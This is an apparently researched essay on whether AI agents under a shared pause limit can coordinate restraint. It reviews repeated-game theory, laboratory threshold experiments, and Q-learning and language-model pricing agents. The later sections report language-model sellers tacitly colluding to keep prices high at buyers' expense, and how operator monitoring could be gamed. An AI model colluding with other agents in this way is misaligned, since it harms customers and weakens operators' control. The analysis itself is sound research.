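*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) proves a general version of this result. It assumes that noise affects each player's action independently and that punishments and rewards move all players' prospects together, as price wars do. Cooperation then requires patience that grows almost exponentially with the number of players. As in the example, deterring an agent requires that its own effect on the chance of punishment be large compared with the chance of a false alarm. As the population grows, this is true only if punishment is triggered by totals so far from the expected one that it almost never occurs, so the punishment has to be enormous.

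A pause that stops everyone is a collective punishment of this kind, so the result applies closely as long as agents' activity varies independently. The difficulty disappears when there is no noise, as in an example from Sugaya and Wolitzky where a single yes-or-no signal shows whether anyone defected. Such a signal can support cooperation in a group of any size because one defection is enough to change it. Agents that software runs at an exactly fixed speed could come close to this case, but language-model agents that take a varying number of steps on similar jobs would not.

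Green (1980) had already shown, in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets*, that sellers in a large market cannot sustain collusion without extraordinarily precise information, because each seller has too little influence to be noticed. The result assumes that small changes in what sellers do produce only small changes in what everyone observes. A noisy total meets this condition, and agents in most large populations under one limit probably see only a noisy total.

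*When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?* (Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer, 1998) studies one large player facing many small ones, much as an operator faces a population of agents. The large player can observe each small player separately, though with noise. The small players still become negligible as their number grows, provided the large player's number of possible actions stays bounded. An operator that can only pause everyone or no one has just two actions, so detailed logs of each agent would do little to encourage restraint unless the operator could also respond to agents individually.

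Pai, Roth and Ullman reached a related conclusion in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) for signals that satisfy differential privacy, a data-protection condition under which no single player's action changes the probability of any signal by much. If the signals are private enough and patience is fixed, players choose approximately what they would choose in a single round. An operator that added noise to the published total to protect its customers' data would thus weaken the agents' reasons to hold back.

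These results are about what agents can infer or trigger through a signal, so the amount of information in the signal matters. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure it by *channel capacity*, C, the most that the signal can reveal in one round about what all the players did. They show that players behave almost as they would in a single round when

(1 − δ) × N/C

is large, where N is the number of players. Roughly, 1/(1 − δ) is the number of rounds an agent looks ahead. If C stays fixed, that number has to grow at least in proportion to the population. Whether or not a pause occurred provides at most one bit of information an hour. An exact total between 0 and 1,000 provides at most about ten bits, which is still only a tenth of a bit per agent. Unlike the exponential requirement, this one applies to any way of rewarding or punishing the agents.

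AI agents could be patient enough to meet the milder requirement. A service that runs for a year goes through nearly 9,000 hourly rounds. But an agent that exists only to complete one job might last for only two or three. It would look further ahead only if it cared about the agents that came after it, for example because they served the same company.

Copies of one model may also make the same errors at the same time, so their noise may not be independent. Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound weakens as the groups that share noise grow, and if the whole population shares it, the bound no longer depends on population size. But shared noise doesn't make the total more useful. If all 100 agents' counts rose and fell together, the standard deviation of the total would be 400 instead of 40, and one agent's 5 extra tasks would be even harder to notice.

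### Why fast reactions make it worse

Faster adjustment can make restraint harder to sustain, even though it lets agents respond sooner when somebody takes too much. Sannikov and Skrzypacz found this for two firms that sell identical goods and see only a noisy price. They assume that the price depends on total output alone, apart from the noise, and that information arrives continuously, without sudden events. As the time between output adjustments shrinks to zero, so does the profit that the firms can gain from collusion.

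In the example of the 100 agents, an agent that speeds up for an hour adds 5 tasks to a total with a standard deviation of 40, so the noise is 8 times as large as the agent's contribution. Over 36 seconds, it adds 0.05 tasks to a total with a standard deviation of 4, so the noise is 80 times as large. Agents that decide every 36 seconds whether to punish therefore have much weaker evidence, and their false alarms destroy more value than restraint creates.

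Judging the whole hour at once doesn't solve the problem if the agents can watch the count as it rises. If the count is low after half an hour, the agents know they have room to speed up. If it is high, each agent can hope that the others will slow down enough to avert the pause. Because each agent expects the others to do part of the slowing down, it has a reason to go faster from the start.

In a numerical example from Sannikov and Skrzypacz, perfect collusion would raise the firms' profits 12.5% above the level without collusion, but firms that can adjust 100 times a year can gain at most 1.5%. Very slow adjustment also hurts collusion, because a firm that cheats can profit for a long time before anyone reacts, so the best speed is in between. Firms that could easily check one another's reaction speed would settle on that middle speed in the most profitable equilibrium. But if each could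 choose its speed in secret, each would react as fast as possible.

Rewarding one firm at the other's expense doesn't help in the basic model, because the price doesn't show which firm sold too much. Suppose the firms take turns as the only seller, and a price drop makes the idle firm wait longer for its turn. The active firm then has a reason to push the price down so that it can keep selling. Agents that tried to enforce turns using only the total would have a similar problem.

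The theory fits fast agents if they can see a live count and change pace within the hour. Many small tasks also look much like a continuous stream. The theory fits less well if trouble comes as sudden events, such as server crashes, that happen more often when agents work faster. Sannikov and Skrzypacz note that punishing players after such an event can sustain some cooperation even when players act very frequently, because the event is much stronger evidence than a small movement in a noisy total.

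How often the agents see the total matters as much as how fast they can act. Sannikov and Skrzypacz argue that frequent moves do little harm to collusion if market data arrive infrequently, and that a delay in the data can also make collusion possible again. An operator could therefore read the count continuously, to stop the agents promptly, but publish it only once an hour. This would avoid the enforcement delay that made the breaker in Mohammadi's simulation so ineffective.

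### What would restore restraint

The most reliable remedy is to record what each agent does and act against individuals. The record need not be complete. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that if random audits reveal what some players did, sufficiently patient players can cooperate even when the audits provide little information in total. For a given amount of information, the patience they need grows only slightly faster than the population, rather than exponentially.

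Suppose the operator asks all 100 agents to stay at 5, checks ten of them at random each hour and pauses only those whose records show that they chose 10. An agent that speeds up gains 5 tasks and has a one-in-ten chance of being checked. If the records are accurate, an individual pause that makes it miss 50 tasks is enough to deter it, and agents that hold back lose nothing. The same pause would work for 10,000 agents, as long as the operator checked a tenth of them.

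Real cartels seem to have learned the value of individual records. Sannikov and Skrzypacz describe how producers of lysine, an amino acid, first tried to maintain a target price and blamed one another when it fell. They then had their trade association collect each company's output every month, and a company that sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the federation of maple syrup producers in Quebec, which monitors the individual sales of its more than 7,000 members and can fine them or seize their syrup. Both groups could communicate and make rules, so they are evidence that individual records help, but not that tacit coordination works.

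If the operator can use only totals, it can make the groups smaller and reduce the noise. The table compares three cases, assuming that agents are very patient and a slow agent is deciding whether to go from 5 to 10. Each pause applies only to the agents under that limit.

| Agents under one limit | Noise per agent (standard deviation) | Expected total below the limit | Hourly chance of a pause | Chance if the agent speeds up | Shortest pause that deters it |
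|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 tasks | 40 tasks | 15.9% | 19.1% | None is long enough |
| 100 | 1 task | 20 tasks | 2.3% | 6.7% | 47 hours |
| 10 | 1 task | 7 tasks | 1.3% | 26% | 5 hours |

Reducing the noise makes deterrence possible for 100 agents, but they would spend more than half their time paused, because noise would trigger a 47-hour pause after an average of 44 hours of work. Ten groups of ten would each work for about 75 hours between five-hour pauses. Each group's limit would be 57 tasks an hour, so together the groups could do at most 570 without triggering a pause, which is below the original 600.

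An operator could reduce noise by counting something agents control directly, such as the jobs they start, and leaving out retries caused by a failing server. This works only if the retries aren't part of the harm the limit is meant to prevent. Separate limits also have a drawback, because a busy group can't use a quiet group's spare allowance.

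## Laboratory experiments with people under shared thresholds

Theory allows both restraint and racing under the same rule, so experiments with real money are useful for seeing which people choose. No laboratory experiment found so far fully reproduces an aggregate pause rule. Several resemble it in one respect, which is that group members must together hold back by a set amount, and all of them lose if they hold back too little.

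### A shared target and a large loss

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave each of six players €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund. The group needed €120 by the end, an average of €20 per player. Players kept whatever they had left if the group reached the target, but risked losing all of it if the group fell short.

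Putting money into the fund corresponds to restraint, like the 400 tasks an hour that the 100 agents must give up between them.

The researchers varied the risk of losing everything after a failure. The table compares what a player could expect to take home if everyone gave half their money and if nobody gave any.

| Risk of losing the remaining money | Take-home if everyone gives half | Average take-home if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
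|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

With a 10% risk, players are better off on average giving nothing, and with a 50% risk it makes no difference, so the failures in those groups are weak evidence about coordination. With a 90% risk, players would take home five times as much by meeting the target, but half the groups still missed it. Later groups did about as well, with 60% of the six-player groups in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reaching the target in their first game.

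If an operator only sometimes pauses agents after they exceed the limit, the agents face something like the 50% game. Always pausing them is a stronger threat in that respect. But the players stood to lose everything they had left, which is closer to a permanent shutdown than to an hour's pause.

The players also had advantages that agents might lack. After every round, they saw what each of the others had given, so they could respond to a low contribution in the next round. If the group succeeded, the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, which gave some players a separate reason to contribute.

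### How precisely people must know the threshold

In theory, agents who are uncertain about the limit stop holding back once the range of possible limits is wider than the number of tasks an agent would lose in a pause. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested a close equivalent with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had 20 poker chips to keep or contribute, of which the first ten cost 10 cents each to contribute and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed earned each group member 5 cents, and everyone in the group lost €15 if its total was below a threshold.

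In all treatments, the players first proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Everyone saw these numbers, but nobody had to keep to them. Each group played for money only once.

When the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups reached it, and 56% of players gave exactly an equal share of 15 chips. In another treatment, players knew the threshold but not the loss for missing it, which could be anything from €10 to €20. All ten groups reached the threshold. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups gave only 77 on average. Nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the other had a 93% chance of suffering it.

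This suggests that an operator that wants to keep something secret should hide the length of the pause rather than the limit. The shortest possible pause would still have to be long enough to be a deterrent. In the experiment, a player who gave 10 chips instead of 15 saved a little under €5, so even the smallest possible loss, €10, was enough to deter this if the others gave their shares.

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) then added three narrower ranges around the same average of 150 to find where groups begin to fail.

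Their prediction depends on whether a player gains by withholding one chip. Suppose the group is on course to give just enough to be safe. A player who withholds a €1 chip saves 95 cents, since the chip would have returned 5 cents. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, the missing chip raises the chance of losing €15 by ten percentage points, an expected loss of €1.50, so the player does better to contribute. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, the chance rises by only five points, an expected loss of 75 cents, so the player gains by withholding. Withholding becomes worthwhile when the range is wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

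| Possible thresholds | Average group contribution | Lowest and highest | Groups that gave enough to be safe | Players who gave at least their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.9 | 136–159 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 153.5 | 148–160 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 117.4 | 80–139 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 112.9 | 68–130 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 77.2 | 55–107 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results change abruptly where the theory predicts. With a threshold range of 145 to 155 chips, the six groups that weren't completely safe had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding the loss. With a range of 140 to 160, every group fell short of even the lowest possible threshold.

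Players who failed to avert the loss still gave a good deal, although purely self-interested players in their position would have given nothing. Each chip they gave returned a little to everyone even so, whereas agents that hold back too little to avert a pause get nothing for their restraint.

The range from 145 to 155 also posed a small version of the problem of choosing which 20 agents may be fast. To be safe, a group needed 155 chips, which ten players cannot give in equal whole numbers, so some had to give more than others (for example, five giving 15 and five giving 16). Four groups still reached 155, but their members had seen one another's pledges before choosing.

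These experiments are therefore less informative about tacit coordination than their results might suggest. Pledges were reliable when players knew the threshold exactly. When the threshold was very uncertain, players used pledges mainly to encourage others to contribute, and most gave less than they had promised.

Barrett and Dannenberg also reviewed earlier experiments on uncertain thresholds, none of which allowed communication. In those studies, which typically had five players to a group, players showed less restraint when the range became much wider, but moderate increases had no significant effect. Some of the researchers attributed the effect to mistakes about probability, such as assuming that a more variable pool is also larger on average. The designs differed from Barrett and Dannenberg's in other ways, because the same people usually played every range and often learned nothing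 about the other players until the end. The sharp dividing line at 15.8 chips may therefore not appear when players cannot exchange pledges.

### Charges that rise with the group's total

Laboratory experiments on pollution penalties are the ones that most closely resemble an aggregate pause rule. Most test Segerson's schemes, in which everyone pays when the group's total pollution is too high.

Spraggon (2007) used a design first reported in 2002 for *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions*. Each of six players chose a number from 0 to 100 and earned more for a higher number, from 5 for choosing 0 to 25 for choosing 100. The target for the group's total was 150. Every player paid 0.3 for each unit the total was above the target and received 0.3 for each unit it was below.

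Raising one's number by one therefore cost 0.3, whatever the others did. The extra earnings from each increase shrank as the number rose, reaching 0.3 at 25. So 25 was always a player's best choice, and if all six chose it, the group hit the target exactly. Without the charge, each player would have done best by choosing 100, for a group total of 600.

Groups whose members knew everyone's payoffs averaged 158. Groups whose members knew neither the payoffs nor the size of the group averaged 151, and those whose members knew only the size averaged 175. Each average comes from just three groups, and none differs significantly from 150.

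A pause that lengthens with the excess works much like the charge in Spraggon's experiments, where groups came close to the target even when players knew almost nothing about one another. This is probably the most encouraging laboratory result for tacit coordination, although it depends on the operator setting the charge correctly.

Groups did worse when the players differed. Spraggon let three players choose numbers up to 125 and three choose numbers up to 75, which made their best choices 50 and 0 respectively. Average totals ranged from 170 to 197, depending on what the players knew.

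An operator that looks only at the total can also miss a poor division of effort. If all six of these players chose 25, the total would be on target at 150, but the group would achieve only 89% of the possible improvement, because the players with high maximums would hold back too much and the others too little. *Exogenous Targeting Instruments with Heterogeneous Agents* likewise found that penalties could bring a group of unequal players to its target, but with "substantial inefficiency and inequality".

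*Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards* (Spraggon, 1998), the working paper behind the 2002 study, reports the same gap between group and individual results. It compared four schemes, some with a single equilibrium and some with several. Spraggon concluded that a well-designed scheme can bring a group to its target, including under uncertainty and with experienced players. An earlier experiment by Nalbantian and Schotter had suggested that groups needed costly monitoring or competition between teams.

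However, no scheme ensured that every individual complied, and people who made the right choice could still pay heavy fines. In the design with a target of 150, a player who chose 25 while the other five chose 100 would owe 112.5, more than four times the most anyone could earn from their own choice.

Spraggon (2002) also found that 66.7% of individuals in these experiments made choices consistent with maximising their own payoff, 27.8% seemed to have other preferences, and 5.6% chose at random. When the best choice was not an obvious number, players on average started at an obvious number and moved toward the best one over time. Agents that encounter a rule only once or twice would have little chance to make this adjustment.

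### Fixed fines and what communication changes

A pause of fixed length is more like a fixed fine. Cochard, Willinger and Xepapadeas (2005), in *Efficiency of nonpoint source pollution instruments*, compared a fixed fine on the whole group with charges that depended on total pollution. In their experiment, the pollution also harmed the polluters, as an overloaded server would harm agents that shared it.

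Both the fixed fine and a tax on total pollution left the participants better off overall than no regulation. The tax was "very efficient and reliable", and the fine was "fairly" so. For an operator, this slightly favours a graded pause over a fixed one.

A version that combined the tax with a subsidy for low pollution did worse than no regulation, and its effect varied widely. This seems to conflict with Spraggon's results, since his groups also faced a subsidy and came close to the target. One possible explanation is that groups are tempted to cut pollution below the target when there is a subsidy. In Spraggon's design, a player earned 13.75 if everyone chose 25, but 50 if everyone chose 0. Everyone choosing 0 was not an equilibrium, because each player could gain by raising their own number, but a group could still drift toward it. Agents under a pause limit would not have this temptation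 if they got no reward for staying far below the limit.

In *Collective versus Random Fining*, Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004) tested a fixed fine on pairs of people in Costa Rica who were not allowed to communicate. Each person chose how many units of pollution to clean up, from 0 to 3, and both paid the fine if their total was below 4.

If both players cleaned up 2 units, each earned 74. A player who alone cut back to 1 earned 72, so compliance was narrowly an equilibrium. If both cleaned up 1, each earned 47, and neither could gain by cleaning up more alone. The pair therefore had a good equilibrium and a bad one under the fine, as the 100 agents do under a fixed pause.

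Equilibrium play was the most common outcome, but it occurred only 33% to 68% of the time, depending on the round. Coordination was this imperfect even though there were only two people and each could work out the other's choice from the result.

The same pairs also played a version in which the regulator picked one person at random to pay the fine. After allowing for the order of play, Alpízar and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions. An operator might therefore consider pausing one random agent instead of all of them, which would keep most of the work going. With 100 agents, however, the chosen agent would have to lose 100 times as much from the pause for the average threat to stay the same, and no one in the experiment faced such odds.

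Vossler, Poe and colleagues (2006), in *Communication and Incentive Mechanisms Based on Group Performance*, found that communication greatly affected how groups performed and made schemes with fixed fines more efficient. This fits the theory, because talking helps players settle on one of several equilibria. Agents without a channel would lack this help, but its absence would probably hurt them less under a graded pause, which leaves less to agree on.

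*Collective Incentives and Cooperation in Teams with Imperfect Monitoring* (Mengel, Mohlin and Weidenholzer, 2018) reports an experiment in which teams could commit in advance to punishing everyone if output missed a target. Players saw the exact total but only a noisy signal of each person's contribution. Cooperation was higher with these collective punishments. However, the team members chose the punishment themselves, while a pause rule would be imposed on agents.

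### Two sellers and four sellers

The experiments described so far had a target and a penalty, set by the experimenter or by a commitment made in advance. Sellers who want to keep prices high without an agreement have neither. *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) studied how well such sellers succeed. Participants acted as firms in markets of two, three, four or five, and each chose how much to produce.

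Markets with two firms showed some tacit collusion. Three firms tended to produce about as much as in the single-round equilibrium. Markets with four or five firms were never collusive, and some produced nearly as much as a fully competitive market would.

Restraint under a pause rule may extend beyond three agents, even though it stopped at three sellers in the market experiments. Many of the groups of six and ten in the threshold experiments held back successfully because missing the target meant a large loss from outside the group, whereas sellers can only punish one another by selling more. If a pause is too mild or too unlikely to matter, the market results are a better guide, and even a handful of agents would probably not restrain themselves.

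### Larger groups

Few of these experiments used groups of more than ten players. *Humans choose representatives* had the largest groups, running the collective-risk game with 18 players as well as six. In the first game, 33% of the 18-player groups reached the target, compared with 60% of the six-player groups. The large groups were still the least successful in the third game, but the differences were not statistically significant.

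In another treatment, six representatives each played for a group of observers. Only 33% of the groups of representatives reached the target in the first game, and the representatives gave significantly less than people in groups of six who played for themselves. The researchers suggest that people who act for others may be more competitive. AI agents also act for others, so they could face similar pressure if their instructions reward them for finishing tasks.

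Two other experiments could help separate the effects of group size and communication. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* used groups of 3, 7 and 11 and let some of them communicate in a minimal way. The required contribution per player was the same at every group size. The title indicates that communication helped. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* compared groups of nine with groups of nine split into three subgroups, which is relevant to replacing one large limit with several smaller ones. Its title suggests that dividing the group helped, but subgroups of three are far smaller than most fleets of agents.

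Success in a group of ten may not carry over to a large population. Of the 200 players who knew the threshold in Barrett and Dannenberg's first experiment, two gave far less than they had pledged, and each caused their group to fail. At that rate of 1%, a group of ten would contain no such player about 90% of the time, which matches the 18 successes in 20 groups. In the earlier calculation, a 1% error rate meant that in most hours accidents alone pushed 100 agents over a limit with no spare room.

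### Short games and a sense of fairness

The collective-risk game lasts ten rounds and the poker-chip game only one, but a fleet of agents could face the same hourly limit thousands of times. The agents might learn to hold back, as Spraggon's players moved toward the best choice, or they might learn that one agent's extra work rarely triggers a pause. These games are too short to show which is more likely.

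People also bring ideas about fairness to these games. In the poker-chip game, an equal share was the most common choice when the threshold was known, and players said afterward that fairness and trust mattered more to them in that case than under an uncertain threshold. Even when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, 36% gave exactly their ten cheap chips, although each chip cost them more than it returned. Many people seem to accept some restraint when they lose little by it. An agent told only to finish as many tasks as possible has no such habit unless it learned one in training.

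A sense of fairness helps less when people start from different positions. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* gave six players starting sums of €20 to €60 instead of €40 each, and found the unjust division of effort described in its title. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* likewise reports that the poor contributed disproportionately. Agents with different workloads would face a similar difficulty, since an equal cut might barely affect one agent and leave another unable to finish its job.

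Different groups of people also respond differently to the same rule. Alpízar and colleagues ran their experiment with coffee mill managers and students, using the same fines for both groups. When pairs missed the equilibrium, the managers tended to clean up too much and the students too little.

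## Pricing agents that learn not to undercut one another

Programs may not behave like the people in these experiments. The largest body of evidence on programs comes from simulated markets, where software sellers can compete for a million rounds. A seller that keeps its price high gives up customers it could win by undercutting its rivals, and relies on those rivals to keep their prices high too. An agent that shows restraint under a pause limit also gives up a gain now and relies on others to do the same. Tacit collusion among sellers harms buyers, however, while an operator would often welcome restraint under a pause limit.

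### How Q-learning works

Most of the early experiments used Q-learning, a trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a table of estimates. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates the long-run value of taking action a in situation s. After every action the algorithm updates one entry, using a formula that Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) set out in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*:

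new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + δ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is its new situation, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate for any action in that situation. As before, δ is the discount factor, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate.

Suppose an agent under the hourly pause limit goes fast after an hour in which the total was 500. Its estimate for this choice is 60 tasks. It finishes 10 tasks, no pause follows, and its best option for the next hour has an estimated value of 58. If δ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is

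60 + 0.1 × (10 + 0.9 × 58 − 60) = 60.22.

If a pause had followed, and the best estimate for that situation were 40, the estimate would have dropped to 58.6 instead.

The agent doesn't need to understand the limit or know that other agents exist. But it learns about an action only by taking it, so it sometimes picks actions at random. Much of the dispute over pricing agents is about this random *exploration*.

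### Two sellers that keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) introduced the market that most later studies use. Two Q-learning sellers set their prices at the same time in each round. Each unit costs 1 to make. The cheaper seller gets more of the customers but not all of them, and some customers buy nothing. The competitive price, which is the single-round equilibrium, is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, is about 1.92. Each seller chooses among 15 prices and remembers only the last price that each of them charged, so it faces 225 possible situations and its table has 3,375 entries.

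The researchers measured excess profit as

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

which is 0 if the sellers compete fully and 1 if they earn as much as a monopoly.

The sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price. To find out why, the researchers forced one seller to cut its price for one period, then let both choose their own prices again. The rival cut its price too, and both later returned to the high price, as they would if they had learned to punish undercutting temporarily.

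Learning took about a million periods, or 114 years at one price change an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) tested a newer algorithm, soft actor-critic, in the same market. It uses neural networks, so what it learns about one price also changes its estimates for nearby prices. Some pairs of sellers reached stable high prices in about 50,000 periods, or still nearly six years of hourly changes. Across 100 simulations, Δ averaged about 30% and ranged from 10% to 60%.

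Frick also ran the forced price cut test, after switching off learning. For one period, one seller charged the price that would earn it the most given its rival's last price. In 36% of tests, the cut left that seller no better off. In those cases, the rival cut its own price for one period, and then both sellers raised their prices in small matching steps. In one simulation that Frick examined closely, the sellers returned to the high price after a small cut but settled near the competitive price after a large one. If agents under a pause limit learned a similar rule, a single large burst of activity could cause them to abandon restraint and keep racing.

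The 36% figure alone is weak evidence of punishment. After only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41% of the tests had the same result, probably because a seller gains little by changing a price that is already competitive. However, sellers that did profit from a cut usually gained only hundredths of a percent.

Waltman and Kaymak (2008) come closer to a limit on activity, because their Q-learning agents choose how much to produce. When one agent produces less, the market price rises slightly for all of them. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites their study as finding that production moved toward the level a monopoly would choose. *The Illusion of Collusion* (Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan, 2026) reports that the agents cooperated without basing their choices on what their rivals had done. Trial and error can therefore lead agents to limit their own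 activity even when they don't track who else is holding back. However, withholding one task under a pause limit usually changes nothing, unlike withholding one unit in this market.

### Punishment, or never finding out that undercutting pays

The forced price cuts suggest that sellers keep prices high because they expect retaliation. They may instead never have discovered that undercutting is profitable. The difference matters for a pause rule because agents that hold back out of ignorance will speed up once they discover that they can usually do so without consequences.

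A seller may answer a rival's price cut with its own to punish the rival, giving up some short-term profit, or simply because a cut is its most profitable reply. Dorner (2021) draws this distinction in *Algorithmic collusion*, a sceptical review. Both kinds of cut discourage undercutting, but the second also happens in ordinary competition, so only the first is strong evidence that sellers are trying to collude. The same ambiguity would arise under a pause limit, where an agent that speeds up after a high total could be retaliating or could just expect a pause whatever it does.

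In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) examined how Q-learning works and argued that it does not easily lead to collusion. According to Frick, they argue that high prices may come from a failure to learn the best strategy. They also asked why a firm would choose such an algorithm if it could earn more by exploiting a rival that used it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reports that Abada and colleagues found no collusion among Q-learning sellers that explored enough.

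One of Frick's own results supports the sceptics. Sellers using another common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, reached a Δ above 80% in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever their rival did. The fastest and most profitable "collusion" in the study therefore involved no punishment.

Sellers are less likely to stay ignorant if they can work out what other prices would have earned. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) gave their algorithms enough economic structure to update the estimated earnings for every price in each period. Frick reports that this greatly sped up learning but typically led to competitive prices. Agents that see the published total could make the same calculation. If the total for an hour was 560, an agent that did 5 tasks can tell that it could have done 10 without causing a pause.

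#### Learning in step

Douglas and colleagues studied two sellers that know even less than Calvano's. Each chooses a high or a low price and sees only its own profit. If both charge the high price, each earns β, and if both charge the low price, each earns γ. If only one charges the low price, it earns 1 and the other earns 0. Because 0 < γ < β < 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both charge the high price than if both charge the low one.

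Whether these sellers settle on the high price depends on how random their algorithms are. Two sellers with the same algorithm and no randomness always settle on it. Sellers whose exploration fades sometimes do, and sellers that keep exploring at a constant rate never do in the long run.

The explanation is that a seller compares its average profit from each price without knowing what its rival was doing at the time. Let h be the share of its high-price rounds in which the rival also charged the high price, and l the equivalent share for the low price. The high price looks better to the seller when

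β × h + (1 − γ) × l > 1.

Say β is 0.8 and γ is 0.2. If both sellers choose at random, h and l are each about 0.5 and the left side is about 0.8, so the low price looks better. If they always choose the same price, h and l are both 1 and the left side is 1.6, so the high price looks better. In the second case, each seller's records make its price appear to affect the other's, even though it doesn't.

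The same thing could happen under a pause limit. Suppose 100 identical agents always change speed together, and each loses 10 tasks in a pause. In a fast hour, each agent completes 10 tasks but loses 10 to the pause. In a slow hour, it completes 5 and there is no pause. Every agent would learn to go slow, although no agent could prevent a pause alone. If each agent instead chose its speed by coin toss, a pause would follow almost every hour, so going fast would seem better by 5 tasks.

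Few real populations of agents would always act identically. When Douglas and colleagues gave two otherwise identical sellers different exploration settings, 41% of 73,000 simulated games ended in collusion. Language models' replies usually include some randomness, which would also weaken the effect. But copies of one model can still make similar choices, as they did in Ezaki and colleagues' server experiment.

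#### Locking in a price

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove related results for any number of Q-learning sellers that remember the last set of prices and eventually stop exploring. They give conditions on the sellers' learned estimates under which the sellers keep charging more than the competitive price forever once exploration ends. They also show that the sellers have a positive probability of reaching these conditions, and calculate a lower bound on it. This holds whether the estimates start as random numbers or as zeros.

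When learning starts from zeros, the bound is derived from a single path in which every seller happens to charge the same high price throughout exploration. No seller tries undercutting, so none learns that it is profitable. By the same reasoning, the sellers can also settle on the competitive price. Charging the high price whatever happens is generally not an equilibrium, because any seller could gain by undercutting.

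A positive probability can be extremely small in a large population. If every estimate starts at zero, each of 100 agents is equally likely to begin at 5 or 10 tasks an hour. To stay within a total limit of 600 tasks an hour, at least 80 must begin at 5, and the chance of that is about 1 in 2 billion. Agents under a pause limit could still arrive at restraint in other ways, but they are very unlikely to begin with it by luck.

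Copies that pool what they learn don't depend on luck in the same way. Bertrand and colleagues studied two copies of a Q-learning agent that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other, share one table of value estimates, and remember only the previous round. They proved that if the initial estimates are optimistic enough, and the copies learn slowly and explore little, they move from constant defection to a rule called win-stay, lose-shift. Under this rule, an agent cooperates after any round in which both players made the same choice, and defects otherwise. If one copy defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then cooperate again.

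Two copies recover quickly this way, but a large group rarely would. If 100 agents cooperated only after rounds in which all of them had acted alike, even a 1% error rate per agent would disrupt the pattern in most rounds.

### Language-model sellers

Language models can keep prices high without the long training that Q-learning needs. Fish and colleagues (2024) put GPT-4 agents in Calvano's two-seller market for 300 periods and told them to maximise long-run profit. Each agent saw recent results and its own short notes. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, although nobody had mentioned coordination, and small changes in the prompt's wording affected how far they rose. The agents' notes suggested that they were setting prices to avoid price wars.

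Models newer than GPT-4 behave similarly. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used an open model with 32 billion parameters from the DeepSeek-R1 family. They ran each version of the market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, and ended a run early once all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row. Two patient agents met this condition in every run, after 195 rounds on average, at a price of 1.80, which is 22% above the competitive price. The average includes the 100 stable rounds, so the agents had settled by about round 95.

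Differences between the agents often weakened the restraint:

| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one that values only the current round | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but one cannot see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and a Q-learning agent that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Language model and a Q-learning agent that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
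| Both value only the current round | 1.47 | About 0% |

The pairs that included a Q-learning agent did not settle within 1,000 rounds, and their figures use the lower of the two prices in the last round. Under a pause limit, agents with only an hour of work left would resemble the sellers that value only the current round. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, a single seller of that kind halved the price increase.

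Lee tested markets of four sellers using the cheapest models from four companies, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 rounds. Markets where all four sellers used Claude Haiku 4.5 reached an average Δ of 79%, compared with 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek Flash. GPT-5 nano had a Δ of −15%, even though it charged the highest prices on average. In most runs, its prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that the sellers lost too many customers.

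Some Gemini sellers also showed too much restraint. In 4 of 20 runs, all four sellers kept their starting price of 3.00, and each earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, they described this as a stable cooperative outcome. Agents under a pause limit could similarly get stuck at a total far below what the rule allows.

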